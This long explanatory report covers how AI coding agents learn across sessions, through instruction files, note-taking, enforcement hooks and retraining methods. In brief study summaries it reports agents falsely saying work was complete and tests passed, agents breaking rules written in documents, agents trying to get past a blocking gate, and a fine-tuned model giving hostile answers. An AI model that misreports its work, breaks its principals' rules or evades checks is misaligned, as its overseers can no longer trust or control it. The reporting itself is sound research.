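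The agents also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of one of 32 broad types, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Depending on the model, between half and all of the practice playthroughs used a single type, and Opus 4.8 tried a quarter or a fifth as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. An agent can't learn which deck is better if it never plays another one. This behavior resembles conversational inertia, in which an agent copies its own earlier turns, though Epoch AI did not test for that.

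Poor notes were only part of the explanation. When Epoch AI gave the agents a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They were still far behind the expert, so they couldn't make full use of good advice either. A later guide with exact steps helped more, but following steps is a different skill from learning the game.

### Thirteen people play the same game

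The early comparison with people relied on one expert's recollections. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a later human trial that ran from 15 July to 15 August 2026. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional contacts. Some already knew the game, and two dropped out early. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25 per cent bonus for completing at least 10 objectives and another 25 per cent for reaching 15.

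The participants played under much the same conditions as the agents, through a text interface with the same information. They had ten playthroughs, and the better of the last two counted as their score. Since ten playthroughs could take weeks, they could stop early if they announced beforehand that the next two would be scored. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

Epoch AI also wanted to compare how much people and agents learned, but could not calculate this in the same way for both:

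agent's learning = best of the last two in a long run − best of two in a separate short run

person's learning = best of the last two − best of the first two

In the short run, the agent has only two playthroughs and knows from the start that both count. This follows the same idea as the gain measure by showing what the agent can do with almost no experience. For people, Epoch AI had to use each person's first two attempts, because someone who has played ten times can't play as a beginner again.

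That may make people's learning look larger than it was. If a participant spends the first two playthroughs exploring the game, completes 3 objectives, and later reaches 12, their learning score is 9. If they had tried for a high score from the start and completed 5 early on, it would have been 7. The bias in people's favour is probably small, because Epoch AI reviewed the recordings and found nobody treating the early games as throwaways, and the game is hard enough that first scores would be low anyway.

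### One powerful card

In September, GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it had found a way to exploit a card that lets the player avoid much of the game's fatigue and slow travel. Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's work. Earlier models had played the card without taking full advantage of it, and the best human player had also exploited it.

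Epoch AI accepts that this was legitimate play but banned the card on 22 September, because it meant the test to measure whether an agent can master the whole game. Tests on several other leading models suggested that the ban did not significantly change their scores. Epoch AI also reports that, since Astra's release, the leading models have on average outperformed the median human participant and have occasionally matched the best one.

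A high score with the card is weak evidence of learning from practice, since a capable model could recognise the card's strength by reading it before the first game, though an employer might still welcome an agent that finds such a shortcut. The learning scores are more informative. In July they were close to zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more.

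Most recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. If the comparison uses the same learning scores as before, the remaining gap between models and humans could be even smaller than it looks, because the human score is more likely than the models' to be too high. Models went from no visible learning to this point in about five months. The human participants were only 13 people playing one game.

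### What the auditors objected to

Epoch AI had hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine the first version in July. The auditors thought the game itself was an excellent test, but that it "frustrates and weakens" the testing of learning by making it hard for agents to show what they can do.

An agent in this test can carry lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries that compaction produces. The auditors suggested switching each off in turn to see what it contributed. Epoch AI thought this impractical because the models go through several compactions in a single playthrough, so it introduced the short runs of two playthroughs instead. The short runs show how much an agent gains from more practice, but not whether the gain comes from the notes or the summaries.

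The auditors also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. They proposed making the agents tidy their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. It also declined to warn agents when compaction was coming, or to give every model the same compaction method, since customers would normally use the provider's. It tried longer runs of 18 playthroughs, but these made little difference and cost much more.

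Both sides have a point because they want to know different things. A researcher who wants to know the most a model could learn should help it in every reasonable way. A developer choosing a coding agent cares more about how much it learns with its usual software, which is what Epoch AI measures. Epoch AI agrees that its test probably doesn't show the most a model could learn.

How an agent's memory is handled can change its results. When Epoch AI triggered compaction at 250,000 tokens instead of at about 90 per cent of the context window, GPT-5.5 completed almost three more objectives and Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half fewer. Each difference is about as large as the gain most leading models made from eight extra rounds of practice in October.

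### Astra's notes

Memory has an even larger effect in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

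Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent with only its notes and up to 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's tools. The difference was greatest when ARC Prize set the model to low reasoning effort, where the score rose from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent. In games that Astra solved both ways, it also used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's tools, perhaps because it didn't have to work everything out again.

Astra invented a compact notation for each game, and ARC Prize thought its notes were more precise than those of other models. An entry such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. Other entries explain how a mechanism works or list the next few moves in order. But the notes evidently left out things that the model needed later. Similarly, of the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with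 both a notepad and full history, two did worse with the notepad.

With OpenAI's tools, Astra also learned quickly by human standards. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. In another harness that let it run code, it built up a small set of programs as it played. In a maze game, it began with one for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' moves.

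All of this learning took place within individual games, which have fixed rules and a definite end. An agent that can work out a new game in a few dozen moves should be able to find its way around an unfamiliar repository just as fast. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether the agent would do better in its tenth week on a job than in its second. By the tenth week, most of what is left to learn concerns exceptions, old decisions and the preferences of particular people.

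### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the research group ByteDance Seed at TikTok's parent company, gives agents tasks that last at least 12 hours, with some runs continuing beyond 72, which is a little closer to a working week. ByteDance Seed modelled the workspaces and feedback on real practice, and each task leaves plenty of room for improvement. The main finding is a scaling law, a formula relating agents' performance to the time they spend interacting with the environment. The formula fits the results with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

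A score that rises over 12 hours can have more than one cause, however. Suppose an agent spends the time making a program run faster. It might try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help, so the program gets better without the agent becoming more skilled. Or it might learn which kinds of change tend to work and reach a good result much sooner on the next program. Giving a second, related program to both this agent and one without the 12 hours of experience would show how much the first had learned.

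## Can notes and instruction files take the place of learning?

On Tuesday the agent committed unformatted code because nothing in its new session mentioned the formatter. The developer could have prevented this by writing the three rules into a file that the harness loads every morning. Such notes carry rules from one day to the next and change how agents work. But in controlled tests they have barely changed how many tasks agents complete, and an agent can read a rule and still break it. Having a program enforce a rule, where possible, is usually safer than relying on a note.

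### How a rule reaches the next session

Most coding agents look for an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the repository's main folder. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot load this file automatically at the start of a session. The rule about `gen/` is therefore in the context before the agent does anything. A survey, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), found that the median project gave its agents 818 words of instructions, and one in ten gave more than 3,000.

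The file contains only what somebody has put in it. A developer who explains a rule in the chat and never copies it into the file will have to explain it again. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that collects a project's requirements and conventions before the agent starts on any task. It might detect that nobody edits `gen/` by hand, but it can't find a preference that has left no trace in the repository, such as a developer's wish to be asked about migrations.

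The agent can also write notes for itself. According to Anthropic's early 2026 documentation for Claude Code, the agent saves what it learns about a project, and the harness loads the first 200 lines of the main notes file into each session. The agent chooses when to open its other notes. The rule about `gen/` can get lost when the agent writes its notes or when it reads them. On Monday evening, the agent may record that the export feature is finished but leave out the rule, as summaries often do. Or it may put the rule in its notes on the build system and not open them on Tuesday, because the task seems to be about invoices.

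Other systems store past messages or facts and fetch the entries most similar to the current request. This works for a question like how the team fixed invoice rounding last month, but it works poorly for the rule against editing `gen/`, because a request to fix a failing date test has almost nothing in common with that rule.

### Playbooks that grow with each task

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, the playbook system tested in *Continual Learning Bench*, which is a more organised kind of note-taking. A model attempts a task and marks which entries in its playbook helped or misled it. A second call to the model, the Reflector, reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons. A third, the Curator, turns the lessons into short entries, and ordinary code adds them to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped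 or done harm.

The separate entries are there to prevent what the researchers call context collapse. In an earlier system, the model rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had with no notes.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.5, using only feedback such as whether the agent's code ran. On a task of labelling financial documents, the model scored 70.7 per cent without a playbook, 76.7 with one that ACE built using the right answers, and 67.3 with one built without them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also has an agent revise the method of taking notes, and reports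 better results than ACE with fewer tokens.

This dependence on feedback is a serious problem for the rule about `gen/`. When the agent edited the generated file on Monday, the test passed. A Reflector given only test results could record the edit as a useful trick and mark the rule against it as harmful. The mistake becomes evident when the generator next runs, perhaps in an unrelated session.

### Do instruction files help?

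*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four agents attempted each task with no file, with a model-written file, and with the developers' file. A result counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

The developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, and the model-written files lowered it by 2 per cent. Each change on its own could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file probably is not. On 300 further tasks from better-known projects, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 per cent. Both kinds of file made the work more expensive.

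| Model | Cost per task, no file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The agents did take the files into account. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the cost. Many files include an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took no fewer steps to reach the code they had to change.

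*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks. In one condition, the agent could open wiki pages as needed instead of having a file always in its context.

| Agent | No file | File always loaded | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 59% | 57% | 53% |

Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks, so these figures rule out only a large effect. The failures are more informative. In one near miss, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Nothing in the instruction file would have helped, because the problem was a poor design choice rather than a missing fact about the project.

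One line in one file did seem to matter, a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the work took about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact. It may still help explain why Lulla and colleagues, cited by Voria and colleagues, found that agents finished 29 per cent faster in projects with an AGENTS.md, while Gloaguen's team found higher costs. An instruction file can save work by warning about slow tests or add work by telling the agent to test everything.

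These success rates don't measure what the developer wants from the three rules. Unformatted code passes hidden tests as well as formatted code does, and a hand edit in `gen/` also passes them until the generator runs. The figures for uv are better evidence that a line about the formatter would have had an effect on Tuesday.

### Rules that agents read and break

Voria and colleagues wrote scripts to check individual instructions against 6,541 commits by agents in 268 real-world repositories. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply between those they followed consistently and those they almost never followed, so the average compliance rate is a poor guide to any one rule. A developer who sees the agent running the formatter can't assume that it is also staying out of `gen/`.

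Some models break a rule much more often when it is in a document than when it is in the user's request. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, for example by sending a payment that still lacked a signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2 per cent when it was in an internal document that the task pointed to. Six of the models broke the rules in documents at least half the time, and the other six hardly ever did.

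In a second set of runs, which pressed the agent to keep going until the work was done, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. In most of the violations that another model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. An AGENTS.md file falls somewhere between a rule in the user's request and a rule in a document, since the harness presents its contents as instructions but the user doesn't repeat them in the request. A rule that exists only on a wiki page is closer to the second, worse case, so the developer should at least move it into the instruction file.

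Following an instruction file can also do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word file whose instructions included doing exactly what the task asked and adding idempotency keys, which stop a system from processing the same request twice. The tasks didn't call for such keys, so the two rules conflicted. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex followed the file, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. The tests it had run were its own, which did pass. Codex scored 100 per cent with a neutral file of the same length, so the conflict between the rules is a much more likely cause than the extra text.

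A rule can also go out of date. If the team changes its formatter but nobody updates the file, the agent will start each day with the old command and nothing to show how old it is.

### How many rules can a model follow?

An instruction file tends to grow because people add a line after each mistake. In 2025 there seemed to be a firm limit on how many instructions a model could follow. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Reviewing this work in *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) notes that with 150 to 200 rules, the models broke rules late in the list noticeably more often than early ones.

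That limit has since risen a lot. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun from May 2026 in which current models included all 500 words, so the company added more. GPT-5.5 still included 99 per cent of the words when given 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750. Arize concludes that long, detailed instruction files are now workable, though it concedes that including a word is only a proxy for following a rule.

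It is a generous stand-in, as tests with more varied rules show. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 rules of different kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The same GPT-5.5 satisfied all of them less than half the time once there were seven. Across 15 models, the chance of following any single rule when there were k of them was close to

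0.72 × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

With eight rules that comes to 41 per cent, and the models satisfied all eight in 5.7 per cent of answers. Vasileva found that the failures were nearly independent of one another, which suggests that the rules didn't clash much and that more rules simply meant more chances to fail. Planning the answer beforehand made no difference. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found that by 80 rules none of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a single answer that satisfied every rule, however the list was laid out.

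These tests are harsher than a codebase in one way, because every rule applies to the same answer. Most rules in an instruction file apply only at certain steps. The formatter matters at a commit and the rule on migrations matters at a deletion, so only two or three rules in a hundred-line file may apply to any one step, though the agent has to notice which ones. In *AGENTIF* (2025), which used instructions from real agent applications with about 12 requirements each, models did worse as the instructions got longer. Nobody seems to know the right length for an instruction file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that no controlled comparison supports the common advice to stay under about 300 lines.

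### A fixed place for standing rules

A harness can treat rules differently from the rest of the conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* describes a system that uses a small classifier to identify user messages containing instructions meant to last. The system copies those messages into an "instructional memory" at the front of every later input. From the rest of the history, it includes the exchanges most similar to the current request in full, compresses the model's replies in the next most similar, and leaves out the others.

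The researchers measured how well a 7-billion-weight model kept to instructions from earlier in a conversation.

| What the model received | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.76 |
| The conversation with the model's replies compressed | 7.37 |
| Only the exchanges that a search selected | 1.95 |
| Selected exchanges plus instructional memory | 8.18 |

Searching without a separate place for rules was far worse than doing nothing. The search evidently left out the instructions because they didn't resemble the current question. Retrieval may be a good way to recall what happened, but a rule that applies to everything should be available whether or not it resembles the current question.

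The classifier is the weak point. It caught 89 per cent of lasting instructions, but nearly four in ten of the messages it picked out were not lasting instructions. These false positives do little harm. Adding an irrelevant message to the memory lowered adherence only to about 7.7, while removing the real instructions lowered it to about 2. Such a classifier, like the extractor that protected rules from compaction, should therefore save too much rather than too little. The tests covered only small models, though, and the memory, like that extractor, never drops a rule that the developer has withdrawn.

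### Rules the agent doesn't have to remember

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes these files as context rather than enforced configuration, which is a weaker guarantee than many users expect. For anything that must happen every time, it suggests a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a set point.

All three of the developer's rules can move at least partly out of the prompt. The developer can make `gen/` read-only for the agent's account and run the generator from another account. A script can format the code before each commit, so nobody has to remember to. The harness can require the developer's approval before running any command that deletes a file from the migrations folder.

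Even a very obedient agent benefits from this. If it remembers the formatter at 99 per cent of commits, its chance of getting through 100 commits without a lapse is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and the script doesn't have lapses. Dhuri also tested a gate, a simple program that stood between the agents and a simulated service and blocked forbidden requests. In 5 of 90 steps an agent tried to get past it, three times without the instruction file and twice with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. In runs without a gate, requests of the same kind reached the service in 7 of 45. These numbers are too small to show whether the file discouraged anyone.

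A check works only if the agent can't switch it off. Git, the usual software for recording changes to code, lets anyone skip a local pre-commit script by adding an option to the command, and an agent that owns a read-only folder can make it writable again. Teams therefore repeat important checks on a server that rejects changes that fail them. A check also covers only what its author thought of. If it blocks the deletion of migration files, the agent might empty one instead, and no script can determine whether a migration is redundant.

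The error message also reminds the agent of the rule, and does so better than an instruction given at nine that morning. If the failed write to `gen/` returns a line saying that the folder's contents are generated and that the type belongs in the schema, the agent reads the rule when it applies, as the newest text in its context.

### Are notes enough?

People who think notes can take the place of learning can point out that experienced engineers depend on notes too. Zhang and colleagues stress that people can read a model's notes, correct or delete entries, and give the same notes to a different model. A new hire's mistaken belief may stay hidden for months, whereas an agent's is written in a file that people can check. Corrections also spread faster. Once the developer adds the rule about `gen/` to the repository, every agent on the team has it the next morning, while each new hire has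 to learn it separately. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) even describes instruction files as encoding tacit knowledge about a project.

That is true of facts that nobody had yet written down, but doubtful for tacit knowledge in Naur's sense. Khatri's near misses fit this objection, because those agents needed better design judgement, which no sentence in the file would have supplied. The expert's guide to Epoch AI's board game had the same limitation.

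The second objection is that each new line reduces the attention a model gives to the others. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, arguing that models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what is relevant. The evidence is mixed. Playbooks raised scores on AppWorld, and Gloaguen's team found that the length of an instruction file had no significant effect on success. But those tests measured whether models finished their tasks, and a model with too many instructions would probably first miss small rules that don't affect whether it finishes.

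Notes seem able to replace much of what a new hire learns in the first week or two, such as which folder to leave alone and how to run the tests. They replace less of what an engineer learns in later years. The team can write down that one customer never upgraded and still needs migration 0042, but somebody has to discover that first, often by breaking something. An engineer who has been through that once may think to ask about the other customers before deleting 0043, but the note an agent reads covers only 0042.

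## Why are models not retrained on each session, and what happens when they are?

The developer's agent could in principle train on Monday's transcript and start Tuesday with slightly different weights. No leading laboratory seems to do this with its general models. Training on a little new material can make a model forget things it already knows. The same weights also serve many customers, and a changed model would have to be tested again. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 teach models new facts with far less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, although most experiments use small models and none tests a rule like staying out of `gen/`.

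### Two tasks and one shared weight

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because different abilities share weights. Suppose a tiny model answers task A with s + a and task B with s + b. Earlier training has set the shared weight s to 1 and a to 2, so the model correctly answers A with 3. The weight b is still 0, so the model answers B with 1, but the right answer is 5.

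Gradient descent then trains the model on B alone. Raising s improves the answer to B exactly as much as raising b does, so both rise by the same amount until the error is gone.

| | s | a | b | Answer to A (should be 3) | Answer to B (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| After training on B alone | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| After training on B with s fixed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
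| After training on A and B together | 2.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 3 | 5 |

Training on B alone spoils the answer to A because the calculation uses only the error on B, so s can change even when that makes A worse. Fixing s prevents this, but in a real model somebody has to work out which weights the old abilities depend on. Training on both tasks together, which researchers call replay, also works. The network that learned about penguins kept its other knowledge this way.

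Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount of material to replay keeps growing as a model gains experience. They also taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, without replay, and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, lowered its score by 89 per cent.

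The score fell by 71 per cent with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, then A and B together contain about 524,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 67 million in W. But the model uses this addition to W in every computation, whatever the topic, so it can still interfere with old knowledge.

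### Thirty tokens in a day's work

The three rules take up about 30 tokens of a transcript that may run to hundreds of thousands. If the model were trained to predict the whole transcript, it would mostly learn to reproduce test output and its own actions, including the hand edit in `gen/` and the deleted migration.

Training on the important text alone doesn't work well either. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on single short passages and then asked it about each passage without showing it the text. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training and 33.5 per cent afterwards. Training harder on the same few sentences is risky. Lin and colleagues warn that repeated updates are more likely to damage the model's general abilities when the material is as small and narrow as one user's message.

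### One model, many customers

Providers run many customers' requests through the same copy of the weights. If training on the developer's rule changed that copy, the agent might refuse to edit a folder called `gen/` for another customer who writes those files by hand. It might also reveal something about the developer's private project. Jessy Lin, who led the trivia experiment and co-founded the start-up Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning* that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what others want.

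The provider could give each customer a separate copy, but a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes. A LoRA adapter for such a model might be about one gigabyte, which is much more practical, but the provider would still have to load the right adapter for every request. Each update would also make the cached values from earlier text useless, as happens when a session switches to a different model.

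Removing a rule is also harder. If the team stops using the generator, somebody can delete one line from an instruction file, but nobody can identify which numbers in an adapter hold the rule. The provider would probably have to train a new adapter without the rule. Dan Biderman, Engram's other co-founder, concedes in the same interview that facts that change all the time are hard to put into weights.

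### Changes outside the lesson

Before releasing a model, companies test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the results apply only to the weights they tested. A company that updated the weights after every session would have to repeat the tests each time or show that such a small change could not affect the results.

Showing that is difficult because narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching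 a class, so the model seems to have learned something about intentions as well as code.

Those examples were deliberately bad, and an ordinary day's work on a codebase should be much less harmful. But the developer would only have reason to ask the agent about the project, so they might never notice a change of this kind.

### Training a prompt into the weights

In context distillation, a model learns to act without a prompt as it did with one. The version that can read the prompt is the teacher and the version that can't is the student. Training looks for new weights θ′ that make the student's answers as close as possible to the teacher's:

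P(y | x ; θ′) ≈ P(y | C, x ; θ)

In the developer's case, C would be the three rules and x would be a request such as fixing a failing date test. The teacher corrects the type in the schema because the rule is in its context, and the student learns to do the same without the rule. If the requests don't identify their repository, the student may learn to avoid `gen/` in every repository.

Most early versions trained the student on answers written by the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the answers. For each request, the teacher sees an expert's example answer, and the student attempts the request without it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token, so it also covers how to continue after an early error. For example, if the student opens a file in `gen/`, the teacher's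 probabilities indicate what to do next, which a set of perfect answers could not show because none of them would open that file.

The teacher, which is the original model with an example in its prompt, is useful partly because its probabilities stay close to the original model's. Training toward it should therefore disrupt fewer existing abilities. On a set of requests to use software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 per cent without an example and all of them with one. Adding the example shifted its probabilities by 0.68 nats (a unit of information), while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples shifted them by 1.26 nats.

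The test of new knowledge used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen before. Some questions asked about the articles directly. Others depended on the same facts but didn't mention the event, such as the question of which countries required humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
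|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation also caused less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then tool use, then medical questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. Its scores on six general tests also fell much less, though the researchers say some loss of old abilities remains.

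The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns in context. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better, so the method may suit today's much larger models. However, it needs good examples, and Monday's transcript contains a rule against editing `gen/` but no example of an expert changing the schema. The researchers leave learning from users' conversations to future work.

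Student models can pick up odd habits from a teacher model that sees more than they do. Some began answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) cites a more serious problem from a mathematics experiment. When the teacher had a great deal of extra information, the student learned to express less uncertainty, and its scores on unfamiliar problems fell by up to 40 per cent.

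### Letting the model write its own lessons

Zweiger and colleagues addressed the shortage of data with SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists what follows from it. For the rule about `gen/`, it might write that a wrong type in a generated file has to be corrected in the schema. SEAL then trains a LoRA adapter on the list and tests the model with questions, without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing them.

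Training on the model's first lists raised accuracy from 32.7 to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for lists written by the larger GPT-4.1. SEAL reached 43.8 per cent when the model learned 200 passages in one training run. These gains fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works better on documents and their implications than on documents alone.

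The kind of exercise mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning. When the model rewrote the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4 per cent without reinforcement learning and 55.6 per cent with it. Even 55.6 per cent is modest, because the passages had been chosen so that the model could understand them fully when they were in its context.

SEAL has no protection against forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined, though it never collapsed. The method is also slow, since testing a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and evaluation. Each passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, so the developer would have to write questions for every rule. Questions about a rule's wording would be a poor test of whether the agent follows it under pressure.

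### Changing only a few weights

Sparse memory fine-tuning is close to the table row where s stays fixed. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer in their 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only a small number of slots, so a new fact can go into slots that few other facts depend on.

Training only the slots that a fact uses is not enough, because some of them also help with grammar or other general knowledge. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

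score = share of uses in the new material × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 batches in a sample use a slot, it scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. For each fact, training changed the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05 per cent of the memory, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

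The model learned at least as many of the 1,000 trivia facts as it did with full fine-tuning, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full fine-tuning. In a second test, using 1,824 pieces of Wikipedia articles, it again learned the new material as well as it did with the other methods and forgot much less.

These are the clearest figures for learning and forgetting, but they come from a small model that had the memory layer from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been trained, and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the models learned little in the same tests and became much worse at school mathematics problems. It is still unclear whether a rule of conduct would fit into a few hundred slots as neatly as a trivia answer, since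 the rule has to apply to many kinds of request.

### Learning while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes its input. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model continues to train on next-token prediction, using its input as the data, which compresses the text into its weights. An earlier stage of training prepares the weights to learn well this way. The time per new token stays the same regardless of input length, and at 128,000 tokens the model runs 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, while predicting text at least as well.

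Test-time training is meant to process one long input with less computation, and its changes to the weights are usually temporary. Using it for lasting memory would mean saving the changed weights after the session, which would again raise the problems of forgetting and privacy. Compression also loses detail. In an article explaining the method, NVIDIA compares it to a person who has forgotten the first word of their first machine learning lecture but still benefits from the intuition. The method is therefore better suited to retaining a general sense of a codebase than the exact name of a folder.

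*Cartridges* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a replacement, called a cartridge, for the cached values that a long document would produce. The training uses questions that the model writes about the document, including some that combine it with outside knowledge. The provider can then load the cartridge whenever somebody asks about the document. *Cartridges* reports that this method matches the quality of having the document in context and costs less to run.

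A cartridge is separate from the model, so removing it restores the original model exactly, as removing an adapter does. But training a cartridge on new material can still erase what it learned earlier. In a test by Behrouz and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, training on two languages in turn led to catastrophic forgetting of at least one. The developer might therefore do better to train a new cartridge for each version of the documentation than to keep training the same one.

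### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced a more ambitious design to a wide audience, though a first version of the paper had been online since September 2025. The model alternates between a wake phase, when it takes in new text, and a sleep phase, when it moves recent knowledge into more lasting weights and then practises on text it has written itself. The analogy is to the hippocampus and neocortex, which learn at different speeds.

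The design builds on a model called Hope and an approach that *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposes to reduce or even avoid catastrophic forgetting. Hope has a chain of blocks whose weights change at different rates, for instance every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, so the system has to pass that knowledge on before each change.

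This part of sleep, memory consolidation, has three steps:

1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It sets up a student with the new weights and adds a small group of fresh weights to the next, slower block. It trains only the fresh weights, until the student's output matches that of the model before the change.
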